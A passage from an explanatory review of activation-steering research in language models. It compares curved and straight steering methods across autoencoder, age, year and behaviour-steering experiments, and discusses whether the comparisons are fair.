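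Comparisons between autoencoders bear on the choice between a curve and a piecewise code. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual feature directions matched only weakly across autoencoders, but the positions that the features jointly assigned to points on a given curve matched well. The curve therefore seems to belong to the model, while the division into pieces seems to depend at least partly on the autoencoder. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count in much the same way. Steering with a single feature that covers one stretch of the curve would push the state off the curve, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as a reason such steering is often unreliable.

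### Whether the comparisons are fair

Curved steering has an advantage in these experiments because the curve is built from more information. A spline through the averages for all 91 ages passes through the states that the model has when it answers 37, 38 and so on, so steering along it should produce those ages. The straight path is built from only the two endpoints. A fairer test would fit the curve to the even ages and check whether steering along it also produces the odd ones. The reverse search by Wurgaft and colleagues partly answers this objection because it doesn't use the curve, although its target outputs include the intermediate ages.

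The two methods also changed different amounts of the hidden state. In the letter and age tasks, curved steering replaced only the 64 leading principal components of the prompt's hidden state. Straight steering replaced the entire state with a point between two averages, which erased what was specific to the prompt. This difference could explain some of straight steering's worse score. Repeating the straight path within the same 64 components would show whether it does.

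The tasks are also narrow. In the number lists and additions, the quantity is itself the next token, and researchers know the correct order in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as sycophancy, which affect whole answers, may not show their structure so directly. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports that even in classification tasks, a learned curve matches the model's real behaviour less closely as the number of classes grows, although the endpoint still matches the target.

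*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares straight steering with a curved method that does not pass through known intermediate values. The curved method adds squares, cubes and products of the hidden state's coordinates, finds the main directions in this larger space, and takes a straight step there, which becomes a curved step in the original space. Across eight behaviours and traits in two small chat models, the curved method did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, the straight one did better in 5, and one was a tie.

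In Llama 3.2 1B, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking choices by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But straight steering raised the rating for rudeness by 85.7 points out of 100, compared with 26.1 for curved steering. Rudeness and humour come in degrees, so if the theory that a feature's strength follows a straight line is right, straight steering should work better for both. It did in Llama, but in Phi 3.5 mini curved steering worked better for rudeness. The study also measured only the largest change each method could produce, and did not check whether equal steps had equal effects.

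### When a straight step is enough

The length of the step may explain much of the disagreement. On the half circle of years, a straight step along the tangent at 1950 that should add 10 years adds 9.7 and leaves the hidden state 5% too long. A step that should add 40 years adds 29 and leaves the state 61% too long. In simulations by Raval and colleagues, the two methods performed about equally when the data lay on a gently curved surface, but straight steering failed badly when the curvature was high.

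A series of short steps, each with a new direction, follows the curve almost exactly. The path that Bhalla and colleagues used works this way, as does the gradually changing direction in the experiment with Gaussian lists. For a small change, such as making a predicted age two years higher, the local direction could be enough. But a direction fitted at one end of the range would be a poor choice for the other end.

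Straight steering can also work over long distances if the goal is only to move a quantity up or down. The birth-year direction did this for people who were not in the data used to fit the regression, but it could not shift the year by a fixed amount per unit of the vector. Wurgaft and colleagues cite earlier work by Eric Bigelow and others in which straight steering raised a concept's log-probability linearly when the concept did lie along a direction, as we would expect from the log-odds account.
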